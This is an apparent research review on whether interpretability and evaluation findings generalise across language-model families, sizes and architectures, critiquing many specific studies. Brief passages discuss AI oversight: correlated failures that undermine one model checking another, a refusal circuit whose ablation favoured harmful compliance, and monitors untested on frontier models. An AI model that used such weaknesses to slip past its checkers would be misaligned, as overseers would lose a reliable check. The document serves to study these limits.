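where y_clean is the model's performance on the normal prompt, y_corrupt its performance on an altered prompt, and y_circuit its performance when only the circuit works normally. A circuit that preserves all of the performance scores 1. Seth and colleagues disabled the rest of the model in two ways. In patching, they gave the other components the activations they would have had on the altered prompt. In ablation, they set those components to zero.

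Across the six models and two tasks, patching scores were all above 0.9, but ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. On indirect object identification, the ablation score was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B, although all three use grouped-query attention. Pythia-1.4B, which uses a different type of attention, scored 0.54, near the middle of that range. On this measure, which is not the one Venkatesh used, families with the same type of attention can differ as much as families with different types.

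CircuitKIT's results are better evidence that the discovery method works on many families than that those families contain the same circuit. The circuits were large, keeping about 70% of a model's components, and Seth and colleagues did not match components between families. When they repeated the search on different samples of prompts, the circuits overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92. Two random selections of 70% of the components would already overlap by about 0.54.

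The discovery method can also matter as much as the model. In GPT-2 alone, one method recovered 60% of the heads in the published circuit, and another recovered none of them but scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation.

Researchers sometimes get a model's attention type wrong, which is easy to do when they treat a family name as if it identified an architecture. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, switched off single attention heads in six models and measured how many correct answers changed. The largest effects were 43% to 63% in the four models they label as multi-head and 20% in the two with grouped-query attention. That would suggest that models depend more on single heads under multi-head attention, the opposite of Venkatesh's conclusion.

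But two of the four models labelled "multi-head" are Qwen2.5 models, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists grouped-query attention for every dense model in that series. Once those two are relabelled, the grouped-query models range from 20% to 63%, and the contrast disappears.

*Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative emotion, makes a similar mistake. It compares Llama-3.2-1B with Qwen2.5-1.5B as if one used multi-head attention and the other grouped-query attention. But Llama-3.2-1B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads (*Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, 2026), so both models use grouped-query attention, and any difference between them must have another cause.

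### Holding the corpus fixed

Researchers who can't train their own models can at least choose families trained on the same text. Vera Zúñiga (2026) did this in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* to study why language models get stuck repeating themselves. Some researchers attribute it to repetition in the training text, and others to mechanisms inside the trained network.

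Vera Zúñiga gave each of 17 models two random tokens, added the most probable next token, dropped the oldest token and repeated the process. Some sequences reach a token that the model then repeats forever, which is called a fixed point. The measure φ is the share of 96 random starts that end this way. A model counts as a "funnel" if φ is at least 0.30 and at least 30% of starts end at the same token.

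Seven of the models were trained on the Pile and fall into two groups of similar size. The seven include the recurrent models RWKV and Mamba. A recurrent model compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size hidden state and updates it with each new token, instead of attending directly to earlier tokens as a transformer does.

| Size group | Pythia | GPT-Neo | RWKV | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 150 million parameters | φ = 0.43, funnel | φ = 0.05, not a funnel | φ = 0.00, not a funnel | φ = 0.00, not a funnel |
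| about 400 million parameters | φ = 0.46, funnel | none tested | not a funnel | φ = 0.01, not a funnel |

GPT-Neo rules out the conclusion that attention causes funnels, which Pythia and the recurrent models alone would suggest. It is a transformer from the same laboratory as Pythia and was trained on the same corpus, but it isn't a funnel. Vera Zúñiga therefore attributes the difference to something unidentified in the models and does not call it an effect of architecture. The comparison with GPT-Neo was also a fair test, because Vera Zúñiga had committed in advance to withdraw the claim if GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M were in the same class.

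All four Pythia sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters were funnels, and none of the three GPT-Neo sizes from 125 million to 2.7 billion were. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from one odd training run, although testing more sizes doesn't add any families.

Vera Zúñiga also noticed that most of these Pythia and GPT-Neo models move toward the newline token, but only the Pythia models stay there. The training corpus might determine which token a model reaches, while something else determines whether it stays. This explanation is less convincing for the recurrent models, because the two Mamba models were also trained on the Pile but ended most often at "first" and "The".

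The census shows that corpus and size together don't determine whether a model is a funnel, although it doesn't show that the corpus is irrelevant. The eight funnels among the 17 models came from seven families and five corpora, but Pythia was the only funnel among the families trained on the Pile. Vera Zúñiga points out that we can't tell from these results whether families would split the same way on other text. The training schedule, data order and tokenizer also varied. The classes apply only when a model sees two tokens at a time with no earlier text, and in a companion study, adding nine tokens of context changed them.

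### Transformers and recurrent models

If a mechanism appears in both a transformer and a recurrent model, we can be fairly confident that it doesn't depend on attention. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares Pythia with Mamba and reports that most features are similar in both, and that both use the same induction algorithm, with a small difference called the "Off-by-One motif". This is stronger evidence for generality than another size of Pythia could provide. The comparison is partly qualitative, since the researchers had no automatic way to measure how similar the two circuits were.

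Later studies of Mamba and transformers disagree, mainly because they measure different things. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of features in Mamba-130M have a close counterpart in Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which should be active at once. For each Mamba feature, they searched 32,768 Pythia features for the one with the highest overlap,

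J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active).

They counted J above 0.35 as strong alignment, but no pair scored above 0.41. They chose the cut-off after looking at the range of scores and did not measure how high unrelated features would score, which depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share p of tokens have an expected J of about p/(2 − p). If p is 0.05, this is 0.03, and a score of 0.35 would be far above chance. If p is 0.55, it is 0.38, and nearly all the reported matches could be due to chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the scores fall in a narrow range, whereas real counterparts would probably include some very close matches.

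*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports much less universality across architectures. The similarity between Mamba and a transformer was 0.78 when measured on activations but only 0.23 on function, and only 5% of features could transfer from one to the other. Two features can be active on the same text without doing the same job, so high similarity in activations isn't enough to show a shared mechanism.

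Similarity scores can be high even before training. Usama and Chang used centered kernel alignment, which is high when two models arrange the same inputs similarly. Pairs of untrained models with random weights averaged 0.86, compared with 0.61 for trained pairs. A study that reports high similarity between architectures should therefore include the score for untrained versions of the same models.

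Mamba and Pythia were both trained on versions of the Pile, so any features they share might be due to the common corpus. Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that the structure of language matters more than architecture in determining which features a model learns, but their comparison never varied the text.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a matched pair of models at a realistic size in *Olmo Hybrid*. They started from the design of Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer, replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. They aimed to keep the rest the same but made some small changes. The hybrid has 30 heads per layer instead of 32, for example, and 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. It reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens.

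Merrill and colleagues compared the models' performance but did not examine their circuits. Interpretability researchers could use the same pair to test whether induction or factual recall works differently in the hybrid. They should use the versions from the end of pretraining, because the next stage of training used different data and a larger batch size. Because each design was trained only once, they would also need a baseline for how much results vary between seeds.

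### A finding about shared failures

Usama and Chang compared 14 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed (0.90) than on problems that most of them solved (0.83). This conflicts with an assumption in some safety arguments that representations converge on an accurate picture of the world as models improve. If they did, they should be most alike on problems that the models solve.

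This matters when one model checks another's work, because the checker may get the same things wrong. The study's choice of models is a strength, since 81 of its 91 pairs are made up of models from different families.

The choice of problems is a bigger weakness. The gap was clear in science and misconceptions, close to zero in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, and testing many families can't make up for this dependence on the task. Some failures may also have little to do with difficulty. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored higher than the 7- and 14-billion ones, which suggests that the answer format affected the scores.

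Usama and Chang then added a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the gap stayed about the same (0.062, down from 0.067). If these averages cover all 16 models, 91 of the 120 pairs are the original ones and only one pair consists of two large models, so the average would hardly change even if the gap were quite different between large models.

Circuit studies of safety behaviour have usually been narrower. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In the patching test, the circuit preserved 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When they set the rest of the model to zero, the circuit favoured complying with the harmful requests. This second result is a useful warning about editing models through circuits, but it comes from one size of one family.

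### Frontier models whose design is undisclosed

Venkatesh suggests that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume, because most of them use grouped-query attention or something similar. When developers keep a model's design secret, outsiders can't check whether the model uses this kind of attention.

Published designs show that a claim could easily fail to hold across architectures. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, uses multi-head latent attention, which computes every head's keys and values from one compressed vector. In *Through the Bottleneck*, Dhruvil S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) studied a 114-million-parameter model with this design and found all five of its induction heads in one layer. They suspect that the shared vector causes this, but they had no model with standard multi-head attention trained the same way for comparison, and they describe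 the result as an initial data point.

Many recent models also use mixture-of-experts layers, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that these make circuits harder to analyse. A secret model could combine several architectural features that no circuit study has tested together.

Even for an ordinary transformer, six families are a small sample. If a finding holds in all six, and we treat them as independent random draws from the models we care about, the data are compatible with an exception rate of up to 39% at the 95% level. The real uncertainty is greater, because shared training text makes the families less independent and the closed model is probably much larger than any of them.

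Tests across families and architectures can give a good reason to look for a mechanism in a frontier model, and a stronger one if the mechanism appeared in both transformers and recurrent models. They don't justify relying on a monitor that nobody has tested on the frontier model itself. The developer has the weights and can run that test. Outside researchers can usually check only whether the model behaves as the mechanism predicts, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

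## When sizes of one family disagree

When two sizes of one model family give different results, the corpus and training recipe they share can't explain the difference on their own. Those shared factors may be the reason when the results agree, so a disagreement is a more controlled test than an agreement, and often a more informative one.

In the earlier worked example, finding the effect in a larger sibling left the general hypothesis and the corpus explanation at 0.45 each. Not finding it would lower both to 0.10 and raise the probability that only small models have the effect to 0.80.

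That example leaves out the possibility that the first result was a quirk of one training run, which would predict a failure in the sibling just as well. A disagreement shows that some difference between the two models matters, but it need not be size. The training text can still play a part too. If only larger models learn a pattern that is rare in that text, size will matter in this family but perhaps not in one whose training text repeats the pattern more often.

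### What one failure refutes

One well-measured failure refutes the claim that every size of a family does X, but it is not evidence against the claim that some models do X. If the failure occurs in the smallest model, it is also compatible with the claim that all models above a certain size do X.

Researchers can too easily save a general claim by adding such a threshold afterwards. Suppose a researcher checks whether each of three sizes shows an effect. The three can disagree in six ways, and four of these fit a single threshold above which the effect appears or disappears. So even if the results were random, two out of three disagreements would fit a threshold. With six sizes, only 10 of the 62 possible disagreements would.

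Venkatesh's "critical scale" for Qwen2.5, with one model below it and two above, is a threshold of this easy kind. A researcher can't test a threshold on the same models that suggested it. They would have to state the size in advance and then try new models above and below it, preferably from another family.

One failed training run is also weak evidence about other runs of the same size. At the 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% among such runs. Ten failures in a row would lower that limit to 26%.

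### Why two sizes might differ

| Two sizes might differ because | To check this, a researcher can |
|---|---|
| size itself has an effect | test more sizes, then a second family |
| training runs vary | repeat the test on several seeds of each size |
| the small model can't do the task | measure performance before looking for a mechanism |
| the measure has a cut-off | score the same outputs with a continuous measure |
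| the developer built the sizes differently | look up each size's design, data and training method |

More than one of these can be true at once. The last three checks need no new models, so it makes sense to start with them.

Tigges and colleagues checked performance first and left Pythia-70M out of their comparison because it had never learned indirect object identification. If they had looked for the circuit in it and found nothing, this would not have shown that small and large models solve the task differently, because Pythia-70M doesn't solve it.

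A cut-off can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only when all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰. If p is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in three sizes, the scores are 0.001, 0.03 and 0.35, so only the largest seems to have the skill. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that many reported jumps in ability are a "mirage" of this sort.

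The developer's report matters most for families such as Gemma 2, whose sizes differ in training method and amount of data. If the 27-billion-parameter model has a mechanism that the distilled 2-billion-parameter model lacks, distillation is as good an explanation as size.

### Training runs that either succeed or fail

A jump between sizes can also come from chance differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that runs of the same size often fall into two groups, one that learns a skill and one that doesn't. As models grow, the share of successful runs rises gradually. Someone who trains one model per size will see only a success or a failure at each size.

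In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, accuracy across seeds had two peaks, one low and one high. The most common accuracy jumped suddenly at a certain width or depth, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose more smoothly. On a counting task with the same design and training data, the researchers could pick one seed number for which accuracy rose almost in a straight line with size, and another for which it jumped.

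Suppose 30% of runs succeed at a small size and 70% at a large one. With one run of each, there is a 49% chance that only the large model succeeds, which looks like a threshold, and a 9% chance that only the small one does, which looks as if the skill disappears in larger models.

Size did matter in these experiments. Models with one layer never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were. With width fixed at eight heads, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. The addition task therefore required a minimum model size, but most runs at that size still failed. A researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

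Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over all answers. The two groups remained, so exact-match scoring wasn't the cause.

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values and trained them further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it failed to answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around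 25% or higher.

Zhao and colleagues gave the larger model five passes through the data and the smaller model only two, so the extra training may explain some or all of what looks like an effect of size. When more than 20% of the mixture was MMLU questions, every version of the smaller model reached about 25% too. The 80 versions of each model also shared nearly all their starting weights, so they probably varied less than 80 models trained from scratch would.

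Pythia's repeated runs avoid this last problem. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten seeds at each of five sizes on a repetition task. All ten learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

### When the trend depends on the measure

Rai and colleagues asked whether people who trust a large model can trust a smaller one from the same family in the same way. They fine-tuned the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference) and whether two questions mean the same thing (paraphrase identification). They then measured each model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

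One of their measures, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ of the N predictions fall into bin m. Another, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what was actually correct, summed over the possible answers and averaged over all predictions. Lower is better for both.

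| Llama 2 model | Accuracy, inference | Average confidence, inference | ECE, inference | Brier, inference | ECE, paraphrase | Brier, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 0.220 | 0.014 | 0.160 |
| 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 0.190 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 0.170 | 0.005 | 0.110 |

On inference, calibration error steadily worsens with size while the Brier score improves. The larger models are right more often but less confident (second and third columns), so the gap between accuracy and confidence grows. The Brier score improves because it also rewards accuracy. On paraphrases, the largest model is best on both measures. Measuring only calibration error on inference would have produced a consistent but misleading trend across the three sizes.

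Rai and colleagues also used two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, to compare which words most influenced each model's predictions. They listed the top three words for each model, then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of shared words by the number of different words across both lists. One shared word gives an overlap of 0.2, and two give 0.5. For the 70- and 13-billion-parameter models on inference, the average overlap was 0.21 by LIME but 0.57 by SHAP. They conclude that different sizes generally rely on different words, but how different they appear depends a lot on the method.

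Three runs of these attribution tests gave nearly identical results. That rules out noise in LIME and SHAP, but doesn't show how much two 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned with different seeds would differ. Without that baseline, we can't say how much of the disagreement comes from size.

The models' design may also explain the disagreement. Rai and colleagues found the largest calibration gaps between the 70-billion-parameter model and the two smaller ones. They describe all three as trained under an identical protocol, but Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 lists grouped-query attention for the largest model and not for the other two. The largest model therefore differs from the others in attention type as well as size. Attention type may have nothing to do with calibration, but a comparison of these three models can't rule it out as a cause.

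### Trends that three sizes produce by chance

With only three sizes, some measurements will rise or fall steadily by luck. Results from Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues' *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2026) can be used to count how many do. They asked whether a model that does unusually well on one unfamiliar test set also does well on others. They fine-tuned eight models from the OLMo2, OPT and SmolLM families on one inference data set, with three runs per model, and tested them on seven other data sets at many points during fine-tuning.

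A model that has learned the task better tends to do better on every test, so Boglioni and colleagues first removed that effect. For each test set, they predicted accuracy from the model's accuracy on the kind of data used in fine-tuning, and subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy. They then correlated these differences between each pair of test sets. A positive correlation means the model tends to beat its predicted accuracy on both tests at the same points in training.

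In OLMo2, the correlation between RTE and PAWS seems to rise clearly with model size. After fine-tuning on the MNLI data set, it was −0.99 at 7 billion parameters, −0.93 at 13 billion and 0.29 at 32 billion. After fine-tuning on another data set, SNLI, it was −0.58, −0.12 and 0.35. A paper about this pair alone could have reported that generalisation becomes more consistent in larger models.

Results from a second family, OPT, don't support that. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlations were 0.63, 0.28, 0.52 and 0.48, from the smallest of four sizes to the largest.

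The trend in OLMo2 looks even less remarkable when the other test sets are included. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation changed steadily with OLMo2's size for seven of the 21 pairs of test sets, rising for three and falling for four. Three unrelated numbers rise or fall steadily one time in three, so we would expect about seven such trends even if size had no effect. For other pairs, the correlation changed direction. Between HANS and PAWS, for example, it went from −0.28 to 0.59 to −0.49. Boglioni and colleagues likewise found no clear trend across sizes, families or fine-tuning data.

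Checking performance first would also have raised doubts about the 13-billion model. On MNLI itself, where guessing gives 50%, it reached only 61%, compared with 75% for the 7-billion model and 87% for the 32-billion one. It scored 54% on RTE and 55% on PAWS. Its correlation of −0.93 therefore describes small fluctuations in scores close to chance. Accuracy was similarly low in all three fine-tuning runs, but they all started from the same pretrained network, so the cause could be the network itself or settings that didn't suit it.

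### Why a size trend needs several families

A trend can hold across seeds and measures and still be specific to one family, because other things may change with size in that family, such as the learning rate or the amount of training data. If size had no general effect and each family's trend were equally likely to go up or down, two families would agree half the time, and six would all agree one time in 32. Among the pairs of related models that Vega-Barbas and colleagues tested, the larger model dissented more in two families and less in two others.

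A trend may also not continue beyond the sizes tested. In 2023 the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, described 11 such tasks. Some contained misleading distractors or cues to repeat a memorised phrase. When researchers at Google tested larger models, performance on several of the tasks followed a U shape, falling over the original range of sizes and rising again beyond it.

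Variation between seeds can also make a larger model score lower than a smaller one. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found size ranges where average accuracy fell as models grew. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, while the accuracy of successful runs did not fall.

Adding families creates a new problem if the researcher simply puts all the models on one graph. Suppose two families have these accuracies:

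| Family A | Accuracy | Family B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.60 | 13B | 0.80 |
| 3B | 0.55 | 34B | 0.75 |
| 7B | 0.50 | 70B | 0.70 |

Accuracy falls with size within both families, by 0.12 for every tenfold increase in parameters in A and 0.14 in B. But a single line fitted to all six points, with size on a logarithmic scale, rises by 0.10 per tenfold increase, only because the family with the larger models is more accurate overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

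The remedy is to give each family its own starting level and its own slope:

accuracy = a_f + b_f × log(parameters),

where f is the family. In this example, both slopes come out negative. This still doesn't tell us why B is more accurate. B could have a better training recipe, or accuracy could jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters in every family. The two families have no sizes in common, so the data fit both explanations. Testing a 7-billion model from B or a 13-billion one from A would help more than adding another size at either end.

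Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, used this remedy on real data. Their benchmark contains exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. They wanted to know whether larger models have a smaller gap between accuracy in English and in the original language. For questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those in mathematics, they fitted

log[π / (1 − π)] = (β₀ + b₀f) + (β₁ + b₁f) log P + β₂c + β₃c log P + u + v.

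Here π is the probability that a model from family f answers correctly, and P is that model's parameter count, measured on a log scale relative to the average. The variable c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English, and u and v account for differences between languages and between questions. The terms b₀f and b₁f give each family its own level and slope. Romanou and colleagues explain that without such terms, the regression would treat correlated results as independent and give intervals that are too narrow.

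The average slope, β₁, was 0.43, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.73, so larger models were generally more accurate. But the slopes for individual families ranged from 0.08 for Apertus to 0.57 for Gemma. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as many parameters would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 in Apertus and 3.7 in Gemma. Testing only Apertus would therefore have suggested a much smaller effect of size than testing only Gemma. There was no reliable evidence that the gap between languages shrinks as models grow (β₃ was 0.08, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.45).

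Reporting the individual slopes to two decimals overstates their certainty. Four of the six families have only two sizes, too few to show whether a trend is straight. Gemma has six, but one is a first-generation model and the others appear to be from Gemma 3, so its slope partly reflects changes between generations. This kind of regression also moves poorly measured slopes toward the average, which makes the families look more alike than separate fits would.

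### Does inverse scaling hold in every architecture?

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28 percentage points. Hakim reports this inverse scaling in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on all five benchmarks, and draws the unusually broad conclusion that it doesn't depend on architecture.

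The list of models doesn't support that conclusion. It contains four models with at least 70 billion parameters, all of them Llamas, although the description of the method mentions 11 large models. The main comparison is therefore between small models from many families and large models from one, which mixes up size and family much as the pooled example did. The largest Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, the largest Mistral 24 billion and the largest open Gemma 9 billion, so those three families can't be used to test whether models with 70 billion or more do worse than smaller ones from the same family.

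Some evidence comes from within families. On the selected problems, Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters scored 62% to 83%, while the 32-billion model scored 40%. Smaller Llamas scored 48% to 68% and larger ones 41% to 54%, so their ranges overlap. Mistral has only two sizes. Hakim points out that a 2-billion Gemma model beat the 405-billion Llama, but that compares different families.

These figures also come from problems that Hakim selected because small models did better on them. This selection guarantees that all 115 problems favour small models, though the paper treats that as a sign of a systematic effect. With four large models, a single wrong answer lowers their average on a problem by 25 points, so some problems would qualify by chance. A fairer test would select the problems using some families and measure the size trend in others.

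The four families don't differ much in attention type either. Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 all use grouped-query attention, as Mistral does, although Hakim describes Llama's attention as standard and Mistral's as grouped-query. Even a perfect replication would mainly show that the result holds for models from four developers. Testing whether it is independent of architecture would take families with different designs, each with both small and very large models, and a separate slope for each family.

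The experiment that gives the paper its title suggests that the trend depends partly on the prompt. Hakim asked three small and four large models to answer the selected problems briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67% while the small models' fell by 3 points, which cut the small models' lead from 44 points to 15. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, but the gap barely changed on BoolQ, a reading test. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because they write too much.

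That may be right, but the selection of problems complicates this result too. The problems were chosen because the large models had done badly on them, so almost any change to the prompt would probably turn some of the large models' wrong answers into right ones, and some of the small models' right answers into wrong ones. Testing a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity would show how much of the 26-point gain comes from shorter answers.

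## How to report which models were tested

The same paper can contain both accurate and overbroad claims about models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) studies the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. Another language model usually writes a short label for each feature, such as "Olympic athletes". Karne tested these labels on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

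Karne first measured how many active features two versions of a sentence have in common, such as the same Serbian sentence in each alphabet. Karne then checked whether features with topic labels still respond to the same content in Serbian. At the deepest layer tested, these features failed to respond in 30% of cases in Serbian, but in only 7% when Karne reworded the English. Karne ran both tests on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and only the first on Llama 3.1 8B.

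An appendix describes the first result as "robust to model scale within the Gemma family", a claim that three sizes of Gemma can support. The next appendix adds the Llama model under the heading "Cross-Architecture". In the introduction, Karne calls the result "robust across model scales, architectures, and SAE [sparse autoencoder] hyperparameters".

The term "architectures" is based on only one Llama model. That model has a different tokenizer from Gemma's, and its autoencoders differ in training method and number of features. The test is still useful, because a pattern that holds despite all these differences is unlikely to be peculiar to Gemma. But it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, so "cross-family" would describe it better.

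Karne also reports that the Llama results have the same ordering as the Gemma ones, with the highest overlap when only the alphabet changes. In the largest Gemma, the average overlap was 0.73 for a change of alphabet and 0.63 for rewording. In Llama it was 0.48 for a change of alphabet, but Karne gives only a range for rewording, 0.4 to 0.6, so readers can't tell which is higher. A table of averages for all four models would show this.

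The finding about labels has a narrower basis than the finding about overlap. Karne acknowledges in the limitations section that nobody has confirmed it outside Gemma, but generalizes about labels in the abstract without naming a model. Karne attributes the finding to the rarity of Serbian, especially Serbian Cyrillic, in training text. A model trained on far more Serbian could test this explanation, but the three sizes of Gemma can't, because they presumably learned from a similar mix of languages.

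### Four companies and one web

Commercial models raise a different problem because their developers disclose little about them. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. He describes these commercial models as "four independent LLM families".

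All four models gave the wrong answer on 172 items. Their accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%, so if their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about five items. Fukui concludes that the errors come from the web text that every developer uses, not from any one company's design.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported, since a quirk of one company would be unlikely to appear in models from three others. The first half is harder to defend because it requires the companies to share training data, and Fukui argues, when explaining the choice of models, that separate companies are less likely to do so. If Fukui is right about the cause, the four families' training data is not independent, even though different companies built them.

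The models may also share other things that could produce the same errors:

- Their developers may have trained them to answer questions in similar ways. Of the 172 shared errors, 137 were a wrong "yes", so the models might simply lean toward "yes". Asking each question in reverse would test this, although a general lean wouldn't explain why the errors cluster on a few questions.
- Newer models may have learned from text that older models wrote.
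- The answer key may be wrong. Seventy-five of the shared errors concern whether a script is "used for religion", and Fukui acknowledges that informed people could disagree about the right answers. The models' error patterns remained similar when Fukui left this question out, but the other answers could contain mistakes too.

Fukui's main measure of agreement may also overstate how similar the models are. For each of the ten questions, Fukui subtracted from each model's error rate the rate expected from guessing according to how common each answer is. The differences correlated at 0.85 to 0.98 between models. But the expected rate is the same for all four models, so subtracting it gives their results a common component. If two models' error rates were unrelated to each other and to the expected rates, and the expected rates had twice the standard deviation of the error rates, the differences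 would still correlate at about 0.8. Fukui mentions that the raw error rates agree less closely, and readers need those figures to judge how similar the models' errors are.

A researcher could test the explanation based on training text by putting the same questions to an open model with a public corpus, then searching that corpus for passages about the scripts. Fukui also calls the agreement independent of architecture. Readers can't check this, because the developers of three of the four models haven't disclosed even the models' parameter counts.

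### Advice from psychology

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks researchers to begin by stating what kind of claim they want to make, because wider claims need more evidence. Psychologists who use a model only as a tool, say to sort survey answers, don't have to show that their findings hold in other models, but Lin recommends doing so when the study is about the model's own behaviour. Lin considers it a category error to show that a model works as a tool and then draw conclusions about the model itself.

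Lin's checklist includes the instruction "Constrain claims to demonstrated scope". It also asks researchers to choose the unit of analysis in advance and to record each model's version and the date they queried it. When observations come in clusters, researchers should report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If we treat model families as the clusters, it is

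ICC = (variance between families) / (variance between families + variance within families).

A reader can use this number to estimate how many independent models a sample is worth. For example, if the variance is 0.03 between families and 0.01 within them, the ICC is 0.75, and three sizes from each of two unrelated families are worth about 2.4 independent models.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) may mislead when a paper has only two or three families. The paper should still state how many families it has, but results for every model are more useful because others can later combine them with results from other families. When there are few clusters, Lin recommends corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead of ordinary cluster-robust standard errors.

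### Leaving out one family at a time

One such sensitivity analysis leaves out each family in turn. A researcher who has built a rule that predicts something about models can do this in the following steps.

1. Set aside every result from one family, including all its sizes and seeds.
2. Choose and fit the rule using only the other families.
3. Test the rule on the family set aside.
4. Repeat for each family and report every score, not only the average.

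Setting aside one model at a time would be too easy a test, because other models from its family would remain in the data. The same applies to Yax and colleagues' predictions of benchmark scores.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) applied this method to models trained repeatedly on their own output. Such training can damage a model, and Srivastava tested whether the vocabulary of the model's text reveals the damage. A text counted as degraded if the model that wrote it had become at least twice as bad at predicting human writing, as measured by perplexity. The data were 660 texts from 16 experimental settings but only three model families.

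Srivastava compared several ways of scoring the texts. One used only how much the number of different words changed, regardless of direction. Another used the two families remaining in the data to choose the best pair from six measures. The score in the table is the probability that a degraded text ranks above a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Family left out | Degraded texts | Healthy texts | Best pair of measures | Change in vocabulary alone |
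|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 178 | 203 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5 | 81 | 90 | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| SmolLM2 | 18 | 90 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Average | | | 0.935 | 0.908 |

The pair of measures did better on average, but only because of Qwen2.5. The simpler score did slightly better on GPT-2, and the two tied on SmolLM2. The Qwen2.5 result is also less reliable, because four of that family's settings used a repetition penalty that the other models didn't have. The chosen pair was different each time, so the data don't support using one pair for every family.

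Srivastava also left out one setting at a time, which gave the pair method an average of 0.897. Oddly, the analysis by family, which is a harder test, gave a higher average. One setting scored only 0.194, while the other 13 that could be scored averaged about 0.95. The analysis by family no longer counts the low-scoring setting as a separate test. Srivastava warns that the two averages come from different groups of texts, and calls the family analysis "a sensitivity analysis on three already-inspected families".

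That caution is right because three families give only three tests, and Srivastava had seen the results from all of them before designing the analysis. The GPT-2 group may also not be a single family. The study used German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese versions of GPT-2 from other developers. If the group includes these, its members share a design but were trained on different text.

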